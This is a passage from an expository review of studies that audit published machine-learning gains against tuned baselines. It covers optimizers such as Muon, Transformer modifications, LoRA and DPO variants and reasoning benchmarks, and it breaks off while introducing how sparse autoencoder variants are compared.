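Muon's supporters have claimed that it trains language models twice as fast as AdamW, and the inventors of several other optimizers have made similar claims. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the standard amount of data, about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter.

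For the smallest models, they started from settings like those the inventors had recommended and varied one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. For models of up to 520 million parameters, they then re-tuned the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale. Re-tuning at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they extrapolated the best values from the smaller models.

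To calculate a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss at different amounts of data $D$:

$$\hat{L}(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta$$

They then used the curve to find how much data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If Muon reached a certain loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would have needed 13 billion, Muon's speed-up was 1.3×.

| Optimizer | Claimed | Measured, up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
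|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| SOAP | 1.4× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| MARS | 2× | under 1.2× on average | – |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | under 1.2× on average | – |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant gain | – |

No optimizer exceeded about 1.4× in any test. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, all multiply the gradient by matrices. MARS and Cautious AdamW change how Adam treats individual weights, and optimizers of that kind averaged under 1.2×.

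Poorly tuned baselines explain much of the gap between the claims and these measurements. Several of the original papers used a training recipe from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When Wen and colleagues changed only its learning rate, AdamW trained a model of about 100 million parameters up to twice as fast, a gain as large as the speed-ups most of these papers claimed. The SOAP paper included a separate search for good baseline hyperparameters, and its claim of 1.4× was the closest to the measured value.

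Sophia's inventors tuned the learning rate of their AdamW baseline, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. With proper shuffling, Sophia's advantage over AdamW mostly disappeared.

Giving every optimizer the same hyperparameters doesn't make a comparison fair, because their best settings can differ. Lion, which uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing models before the end of training is also unreliable, because the loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls.

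Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) made a similar comparison at about the same time in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, with models of up to 720 million parameters. They trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. They tuned each optimizer on runs close to the standard length and kept the same settings for longer runs, except that they retuned for the smallest model's longest runs.

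In tests on a 720-million-parameter model, MARS and AdEMAMix performed best. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. Neither optimizer uses matrix operations. SOAP beat AdamW in short runs but fell behind in long ones. Lion did well on a small model with large batches but poorly on the 720-million-parameter one.

Semenov and colleagues also show how much weight decay can matter. The original Muon had none on its weight matrices, and a version that added it did much better at every size they tested. In another test, Lion with strong weight decay clearly beat AdamW with none. A team that left weight decay out of its AdamW baseline could have mistaken that result for an advantage of Lion's update rule.

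Semenov and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared SOAP with AdamW on a 583-million-parameter model. The original SOAP comparison let the learning rate fall to 10% of its peak, used very little weight decay and added an extra term to the loss. When Semenov and colleagues let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and removed the extra term, AdamW outperformed SOAP.

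The two studies disagree about whether Muon is better than MARS. Wen and colleagues think batch size is the main reason. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of about 20,000 to 130,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and MARS works by reducing noise. The runs at 720 million parameters used batches of a million tokens, so batch size cannot explain the disagreement there. For those runs, Wen and colleagues point to their wider search of learning rates and their separate tuning of the rate for Muon's embeddings. This is plausible, but they are explaining why their own results are better. They also did not test AdEMAMix, so their explanation does not account for that optimizer's success.

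### Does the advantage shrink as models grow?

For anyone training a large model, the drop from 1.3× to 1.1× in Wen and colleagues' results is more worrying than the modest gains. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did not score better on average across ten language tasks (66.98% for Muon and 67.15% for AdamW). Wen and colleagues also extrapolated the losses to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at the standard amount of data.

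Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute this. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then adjusted the hyperparameters for larger models using theoretical rules that differ between optimizers. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo had a steady advantage of about 1.4× over AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay constant instead, the advantage quickly disappeared.

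They also explain why small tuning errors matter so much. If the loss falls with compute as $C^{-0.05}$, about the slowest rate that earlier studies found, a 2% difference in loss is worth about 40% of the compute. Slightly poor settings for one optimizer can therefore hide its entire advantage.

Weight decay may account for part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues adjusted AdamW's weight decay as models grew, but kept Muon's fixed because it had seemed insensitive to scale in their smaller tests. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon needs less weight decay in wider networks. When they scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay in a way that suits AdamW, Muon's speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1×. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW.

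A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), partly supports this explanation. In the first study's set-up, Muon with ordinary weight decay was again about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. MuonH, a modified version that holds the size of the weight matrices fixed instead of using weight decay, was 20–30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training. However, the 20–30% figure compares modified Muon with ordinary AdamW. The same change can be applied to Adam, and the fairest test of Muon would compare the two modified versions.

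The follow-up also includes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on roughly the standard amount of data. MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, whereas the earlier extrapolation put ordinary Muon slightly behind AdamW at a similar size. The researchers chose the hyperparameters for both runs by hand, so the result is suggestive at best.

Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA ran larger experiments. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, they trained models with 8 to 72 billion parameters on data sets of one and three trillion tokens. SOAP and Muon consistently did better than AdamW. The difference mattered most with very large batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results worsened and the other two remained stable. Large batches let developers spread the work over more processors, so stability at these sizes could matter even if the optimizers were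 equally good with small batches.

The NVIDIA comparison converts learning rates between optimizers using a rule that gives their updates the same average size. Khona and colleagues consider this fair, but Qiu and colleagues argue that a similar rule scales Muon's learning rate incorrectly. Tuning every optimizer thoroughly on a 72-billion-parameter model takes too much compute, so comparisons at this size will always depend on such a rule. The evidence now suggests that an advantage over Adam persists at large scale, although its size is uncertain.

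### Fewer steps or less time?

Most of these speed-ups are measured in training data or in the network's own computation, which leaves out the extra time the optimizer takes. Wen and colleagues justify this by citing earlier reports that good software keeps the overhead of matrix-based methods below 10%, but the overhead is sometimes higher.

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured both data and time for four small models on one graphics processor. They gave AdamW and Muon 23 hyperparameter settings each, trained the best ones with five seeds, and looked at the test data only after fixing all their choices. The table shows the difference in validation loss, averaged over the whole of training:

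| Model | Equal data | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million parameters | Muon better by 3.3% | AdamW better by 7.0% |
| Language, 33.6 million parameters | Muon better by 4.5% | AdamW better by 3.4% |
| Images, balanced categories | Muon better by 17.0% | Muon better by 19.7% |
| Images, unbalanced categories | Muon better by 22.4% | Muon better by 22.3% |

With equal data, Muon also had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. But it processed data at less than half of AdamW's speed, because the optimizer's own computation took up 56–70% of the training time. On the image models, the gain was large enough to make up for the slower speed.

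These proportions won't apply to large language models. Muon's matrix calculations take as long for a small batch as for a large one, and the language models in this test processed only 4,096 tokens per step. With hundreds of thousands of tokens per step, the optimizer takes a much smaller share of the time. Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying their timings to larger models or better software.

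They also measured how much each optimizer depended on tuning. With one setting picked at random from the 23, Muon's average loss was about 13.7% higher than with its best setting, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With the best of ten random settings, both were within 1% of their lowest loss. Someone who can try only one or two settings therefore takes a bigger risk with Muon, at least with these search ranges.

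Image generators show a similar difference between results by step count and by training time, at a larger scale. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. At all four sizes, Muon had lower validation loss after the same number of steps, and its best image-quality scores were 12.9–19.1% better. But AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less wall-clock time. Software that reduces Muon's overhead could reverse the timing result without changing the update rule.

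A lower pretraining loss may not mean a better finished model either, because developers usually fine-tune a language model by training it further on a narrower task. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that models pretrained with AdamW can overtake those pretrained with Muon after both are fine-tuned, provided the pretraining used enough data. Larger models needed less data per parameter for this to happen. The proposed explanation is that Muon's pretraining lead shrinks as models get larger, while fine-tuning makes Muon-pretrained models forget more of what they learned in pretraining. If other teams confirm this result, comparisons based only on pretraining loss will have overstated Muon's value.

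### Muon in large training runs

Developers of large models have adopted Muon despite these doubts. An early example was Moonlight, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. According to *MuonAll* (2025), its developers trained it on 5.7 trillion tokens with Muon, after adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates. Wen and colleagues report that large training runs up to 2025 continued to use AdamW, with the notable exception of Kimi K2, which used a Muon variant called MuonClip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with Muon.

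The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares AdamW alone with a combination of Muon and AdamW for training an image generator. The combination reached a particular training loss after 257,000 steps, a third fewer than the 385,000 AdamW needed, and was still slightly ahead after 1.6 million steps. The developers therefore used it for all their pretraining.

Muon's adoption shows that it works at full scale and that some developers were willing to risk an expensive training run on it. Adoption is weaker evidence of how large the advantage is, because a company rarely trains the same large model twice to compare optimizers. Some developers may also have relied on the early claims of a twofold speed-up.

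### Could the 2021 audit have found these methods?

Shampoo, SOAP and Muon have held up best against a tuned baseline. They change Adam more than the less successful optimizers do, because they use the structure of the weight matrices. All three have done well in several comparisons by different teams, and Shampoo also did well in a competition that measured training time. Most methods that, like Adam, scale each weight separately gave small gains at best. AdEMAMix and MARS are possible exceptions, since they came first in the tests by Semenov and colleagues. Matrix operations are therefore probably not the only way to improve on Adam.

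Schmidt and colleagues could not have tested Muon, which appeared three years after their study. Shampoo already existed, but they left it out because they focused on popular first-order methods. Their finding that no newer method clearly beat Adam therefore applies only to a group of similar optimizers, and later results for that group mostly agree with it. They exempted "structurally novel methods" when they argued that the field had enough optimizers.

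Some of the 2021 experiments would probably have revealed Muon's advantage if it had been available. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) includes a small image classifier for Fashion-MNIST, similar to one of the 2021 problems. AdamW had a test loss of 0.275, most of the Adam variants fell between 0.266 and 0.280, and Muon reached 0.261. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network than the one in the 2021 study, Muon's accuracy was 94.0% and AdamW's was 92.4%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points for each. Ten seeds per optimizer would have been more than enough to detect that gap. The result depends on the measure, however, because Muon's test loss on CIFAR-10 was slightly worse than AdamW's.

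The 2021 design would have been less suited to detecting Shampoo's main benefit. In the AlgoPerf competition, Shampoo saved the most time over the baseline on the molecule task and the vision transformer, where it cut training time by more than half. Schmidt and colleagues tested neither kind of model and did not rank optimizers by speed.

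## Have audits of other method families found the same?

Besides GANs, metric-learning losses and optimizers, researchers have audited recommender systems, network pruning, domain generalization, changes to the Transformer and, since 2025, several ways of training language models. Auditors may detect no difference between the variants and the baseline, or they may find a real difference that is smaller than the published one. They may also find that the baseline beats methods whose inventors had reported an improvement over it.

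### Recommenders and pruning

A recommender system predicts which products or films a user will like. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) questioned the progress of neural recommenders in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*. An extended study from the same year, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), compared neural methods from conferences between 2015 and 2018 with a fixed set of simpler methods, some of which just look for nearest neighbors, such as users with similar tastes. The simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural methods whose results the team could reproduce. This is a clear reversal, although the test somewhat favors the baselines, because a neural method loses if any one of several simple methods beats it.

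Pruning makes a network smaller by removing some of its weights. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected results from 81 papers and pruned hundreds of models under controlled conditions. The papers shared so few benchmarks and metrics that the team could not determine how much the field had progressed in three decades.

### Domain generalization

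In domain generalization, researchers train a classifier on several kinds of data, called domains, and test it on a kind it has never seen. They might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and test on sketches. The baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the training domains and minimizes the average error. Many variants add a constraint. CORAL, for instance, pushes the network's internal features towards the same mean and covariance in every domain.

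Tuning is awkward here because validation data should resemble the test data, and the test domain is off limits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that many papers did not explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters. They compared three rules:

- **Training-domain validation:** hold back a fifth of each training domain and choose the setting with the highest accuracy on these images.
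- **Leave one domain out:** train several models with the same setting, each without one of the training domains, and test each model on the domain it missed. Choose the setting with the best average, then retrain on all the training domains.
- **Test-domain validation:** choose the setting with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test domain. This is test-set feedback, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to benchmark methods. They allowed only one look per setting, at the end of training.

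They tested ERM and eight alternatives on seven image data sets, with 20 random settings for each method and test domain. They also repeated the whole study three times, with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, which brought the total to 45,900 networks. The table shows average accuracy across all seven data sets, and accuracy on one of them, Colored MNIST:

| Selection rule | ERM, all data | Best alternative, all data | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
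|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No alternative beat ERM by a full point on average under any of the rules. On Colored MNIST, however, invariant risk minimization (IRM) beat ERM by 11.7 points when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the test domain, and not at all when they used the training domains. The digits in this data set have colours that help to predict the label, but the relationship between colour and label changes from one domain to another. IRM is designed to learn features that work with the same classifier in every domain, so it should learn to ignore colour. The results probably differ because a model that relies on colour does well on validation images from the training domains, so choosing settings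 on those images excludes the ones that make IRM work.

So two teams could run the same code and publish opposite conclusions about IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

Their ERM baseline also beat the best published scores they found on four data sets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation, careful tuning and, on one data set, more training data. They add that the same changes might also improve competing methods.

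Some methods differed more from ERM on individual data sets than they did on average. CORAL beat ERM by 1.1 to 1.5 points under all three rules on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects. Group DRO, which gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors, trailed ERM by more than 7 points on DomainNet, the largest data set. Each search tried only 20 settings, so methods that are hard to tune may have fallen short of their best. The audit is good evidence against large general gains over ERM, but weaker evidence against a small gain on a particular kind of data.

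### Transformer modifications

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, asked why practitioners had adopted so few of the published changes to the Transformer. They re-implemented the changes in one code base and trained each version on the same web text, keeping either its parameter count or its computation close to the baseline's where they could. They then fine-tuned the models on three language tasks. They also trained each version from scratch to translate English into German.

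Of the 51 variants in their main results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, two of them by less than 0.01. These are some of the scores (higher is better except for loss):

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Steps per second | Final loss | Language understanding | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.66 | 26.62 |
| GeLU activation | 223 | 3.58 | 1.838 | 75.79 | 26.47 |
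| SwiGLU activation | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.00 | 27.02 |
| RMS normalization | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.45 | 27.14 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.77 | 26.82 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.38 | 26.81 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.13 | 23.91 |

SwiGLU replaces a simple activation function with the product of two transformations of the input. RMS normalization is a simpler way to keep activations at a steady size. Both improved every score in the table without slowing training. The Switch Transformer has layers made up of many alternative blocks, called experts, and each of these layers sends a token to just one of them. It therefore has five times the baseline's parameters but does about the same computation. The mixture of softmaxes also helped, but made training more than a third slower.

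The loss is the most reliable of these measures. Narang and colleagues repeated the first eighth of pretraining five times for each model, and the baseline's loss varied by only 0.005. SwiGLU's loss was already 0.055 lower at that point. The language-understanding scores look noisier. GeLU finished with the same loss as the baseline but scored 4.1 points higher, so the baseline's score may be low by chance, which would make all the other models look better by comparison.

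The modifications that helped were mostly small changes, changes that added parameters or computation, or methods first developed in the code base the audit used. The third group calls for caution because some of the inventors of SwiGLU and the Switch Transformer were on the audit team, so the comparison was not strictly neutral. But one of the inventors of ALBERT, which shares weights between layers, was also on the team, and weight sharing did badly.

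Later practice supports the main winners. By 2026, SwiGLU and RMS normalization had become part of the standard design in model families such as Llama and Qwen, and new modifications have to beat that design.

Narang and colleagues deliberately did almost no tuning for individual variants, arguing that a useful change should work without special settings. This favours the baseline, whose settings were already known to work well. As a check, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Only two improved on their first attempt. The best lowered its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain this variant's weak result, but the check provides little evidence about the others.

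Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications (they count 20, including the baseline). They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over 12 language tasks. Three baseline runs averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. After a correction for the number of tests, two modifications were significantly better and five were significantly worse.

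Softpick did best, gaining 0.9 points, and three runs with different seeds confirmed the gain. It changes attention, the step in which a Transformer weighs other tokens in the text, so that tokens with below-average weight get none. The runner-up, HybridNorm, gained 0.7 points in a single run. Zhao and colleagues estimated the noise from three baseline runs, but they tested the gain as if that estimate were exact. Allowing for its uncertainty gives a p-value of about 0.11 even before the correction, which is not significant. HybridNorm also failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

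Seven other promising modifications, including Softpick, did train at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Most had not been significantly better at the smaller size, so the correction may have been too strict. However, Zhao and colleagues ran the baseline only once at the larger size. If that run scored low by chance, all seven modifications would look better than they are.

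They did not tune each method separately either, but they improved on the 2021 design by using accuracy as the main measure. Ranking by loss would have hidden most of sigmoid attention's failure, because its final loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's while its accuracy was 16 points lower.

### Reasoning in language models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a different score each time it takes a test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much this variation matters for claims about mathematical reasoning. The 2024 AIME competition, a popular test, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Across 20 runs per model, scores on such small tests varied by 5 to 15 points. Running one model on different computing clusters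 changed its score by up to 8 points.

The team then re-tested 23 published models with the same hardware and software, the best sampling settings for each model, and ten runs on the smallest tests. Several of the models started from R1-Distill, a small model that had learned from the written reasoning of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. Their developers had trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table shows some of the average scores and standard deviations:

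| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15%, which disappeared in the re-test. Hochlehnert and colleagues accept only DeepScaleR's improvement as robust across tests, but they are probably too strict with FastCuRL. They note that the newer models' gains lie within the range of R1-Distill's individual runs, but an average of ten runs is much less noisy than a single run. FastCuRL's 7.6-point lead on the 2024 test is about 3.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in sampling the answers. It could still be due to luck in training, because each model comes from one training run.

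Other gains were large. Oat-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.4% on MATH500, a 500-problem test, up from 64.3% before that training. Qwen's developers had reached 82.9% by instruction tuning the same model. Supervised fine-tuning on the written reasoning of stronger models did even better. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 88.3% on MATH500, up from 77.1% for its starting model, and 30.5% on the 2024 AIME, up from 12.3%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training algorithm, because the developers also used different data.

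### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a language model. Developers leave each large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and train two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product they add to it:

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $h$ is its output, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and $r$, the rank, is the number of columns in $B$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

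Variants of LoRA change the formula, the optimizer or the starting values of $A$ and $B$. Their inventors have reported large gains over LoRA, such as about 10% on school mathematics for PiSSA and 37.2% on commonsense questions for DoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on such variants, 46 of which used a fixed learning rate. It then compared LoRA with nine variants, tuning the learning rate for each over a grid with four values per factor of ten.

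On a Qwen model with 600 million parameters, the average scores of all ten methods over three runs were within 0.84 points of each other. The team tested only four variants on larger models, where the best and worst differed by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

Their results for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, show how a false gain can arise. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems with 64 examples per training step:

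| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00011 | 15.65 | 19.52 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 |
| Best for each method | 20.46 | 20.68 |

PiSSA scores 3.9 points higher at the lower learning rate and 4.3 points lower at the higher one. With tuning, the difference is 0.2 points, well within the noise. PiSSA starts training at a point where the loss has about ten times the curvature, so it needs smaller steps.

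Small differences may remain. PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.7 points at low ranks and led by 0.3 at the highest rank, while DoRA's largest gain was 1.1 points, at rank 8. Lee and colleagues also mention LoRA-One, a variant they did not test, whose inventors reported a gain of about 2% after tuning the learning rates properly. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a larger study with over 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks, similarly finds that well-configured LoRA can match or beat most of its variants, and that the learning rate matters more than any other hyperparameter.

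### Preference losses

Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers in which one is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with the loss

$$L = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\rho_{\text{worse}}}{\rho_{\text{better}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\rho_{\text{better}}$ is the model's current probability of giving the better answer divided by its probability before this training, and $\rho_{\text{worse}}$ is the same ratio for the worse answer. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to the gap between the two ratios.

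*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and five runs per method. No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse at 38.2%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first at 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9%.

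Both results are shaky. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so a gain would have to exceed 5 points for five runs to have an 80% chance of detecting it, not the 1 point that Li states. ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO could therefore be a real improvement that the test missed. That lead may come from the ordinary training on good answers that ORPO's loss also includes, which scored 54.4% by itself in Li's main comparison.

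A software bug also fed the training data in the same order regardless of the seed. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical in all five runs. Li fixed the bug and repeated some of the smaller experiments, but the 7-billion-parameter results amount to one run per method.

SimPO's poor result with the small model may come from its settings. Li didn't tune the variants and used $\beta = 0.1$ for both DPO and SimPO. SimPO divides each log-probability by the answer's length, so the same $\beta$ gives a signal about 100 times weaker than DPO's for a 100-token answer.

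SimPO's success with the larger model depends on how Li extracted the answers. Under strict format rules, SimPO beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning by 9.4 points (85.8% to 76.4%). Under more lenient rules, SimPO scored about 80.9% and supervised fine-tuning about 80.3%. Much of the change in ranking therefore comes from how the answers were formatted rather than from the mathematics.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which includes experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, also reports that the variants' strengths depend on the benchmark and the starting model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) advises that the choice of data usually matters more than small differences between algorithms. Both are compatible with the losses having small real differences that Li's experiments could not have detected.

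### How common is each outcome?

The table summarizes the nine audits:

| Audit | Methods compared | Baseline | What the team equalized | Result | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 12 neural recommenders | Simple methods, such as nearest neighbors | The set of baselines | Reversal: simple methods could beat 11 of 12 | One neural method, though not consistently better than older learned ones |
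| Blalock and colleagues | Pruning methods from 81 papers | No common one | Conditions of their own tests | No verdict | Unclear |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 8 domain generalization methods | ERM | Networks, data, 20 settings each, selection rule | No detectable difference on average | Perhaps small gains on some data sets |
| Narang and colleagues | 51 Transformer variants | Transformer close to the original | Code, data, nearly all hyperparameters | Real gains for a minority | SwiGLU, RMS normalization, expert layers |
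| Zhao and colleagues | 19 newer Transformer modifications | Llama-style Transformer | Code, data, hyperparameters | Real but small gains: 2 better, 5 worse | Softpick |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 23 reasoning models | The models they started from | Testing only, with 3 or 10 runs | Smaller but real gains for some | DeepScaleR, supervised fine-tuning, some reinforcement learning |
| Lee and colleagues | 9 LoRA variants | LoRA | Data, tuning of the learning rate, mostly 3 runs | No consistent difference, gaps of about 2 points at most | Perhaps small gains at some ranks |
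| *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* | A large set of LoRA variants | LoRA | Code base | LoRA matched or beat most | Perhaps a few variants |
| Li | 19 DPO variants | DPO | Data, optimizer, learning rate, 5 runs | No detectable gain; ranking changed with model size | Perhaps ORPO |

Four of the nine audits found no detectable or consistent gain over the baseline, three found smaller but real gains, one found a reversal and one was inconclusive. Li's study also found a reversal between model sizes. The audits of GANs, metric-learning losses and optimizers fit best in the group with smaller but real gains, although the GAN results varied a lot between data sets.

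Reversals are much more common when counted by method than by audit. Narang and colleagues' study counts here as an audit that found real gains, yet 35 of the 51 variants it tested finished with a higher loss than the baseline.

Whether an audit finds "no difference" or "a small difference" also depends on its precision. Zhao and colleagues could detect a gain of less than 1 point, while Li would probably have missed a gain of 4 points. If both had studied the same methods, their results might have gone in different rows of the tally.

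These proportions are not a reliable estimate for machine learning as a whole. Researchers tend to audit fields whose results they already suspect, and a study that overturns years of work attracts more readers than one that confirms it. Titles such as *A Troubling Analysis* and *A Sober Look* suggest that critical findings become better known. The audits also cite one another selectively. Hochlehnert and colleagues, for example, open by citing studies in which simple, well-tuned baselines beat months of progress in continual learning, active learning and test-time adaptation. An audit that found the published gains about right would be less likely to appear on such a list. A fairer estimate would require choosing the method families first, perhaps at random, and publishing every result.

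## How have sparse autoencoder variants been compared?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a crowded method family in interpretability research. They are networks meant to break a language model's internal activations into parts that people can understand. New variants appear regularly, and their inventors usually report an improvement over earlier ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. These numbers, called activations, hold the information the model uses, but a single activation seldom has one clear meaning because it may respond to several unrelated topics. A common explanation is that the model stores more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover these directions.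 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the approach to decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a list of latents $h$, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E\, x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\, h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and there are many more latents than numbers in $x$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, for example, used 32,768 latents for the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Training minimizes

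$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ therefore gives a lower L0, the average number of active latents.

If this works, the few active latents give a short description of what the model is representing. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows a latent from a small model trained on children's stories that is active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily. Researchers can also change a latent to see what it does. When Gao and colleagues forced a profanity latent in GPT-2 to negative values, the model produced much less profanity.

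The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose that only one latent is active, its direction has length 1, and the value that would reconstruct $x$ perfectly is $a$. The loss is then $(a-h)^2 + \lambda h$, which is lowest at $h = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a latent that should be 1.0 settles at 0.8. Several variants were designed to avoid this error:

| Variant | What it changes |
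|---|---|
| Gated | One part of the encoder chooses which latents are active, and another sets their values |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the $B \times k$ largest latents in a batch of $B$ inputs, so some inputs can have more than others |
| JumpReLU | Sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent |
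| P-annealing | Replaces the penalty with one that gets closer to counting active latents as training goes on |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the input without the later latents |

### What counts as an improvement

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that most new variants aimed at a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The typical paper plots reconstruction error against L0, and a variant counts as better if its curve lies below the others.

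Researchers often measure reconstruction by its effect on the language model. They replace the real activations with the SAE's version and compute the loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

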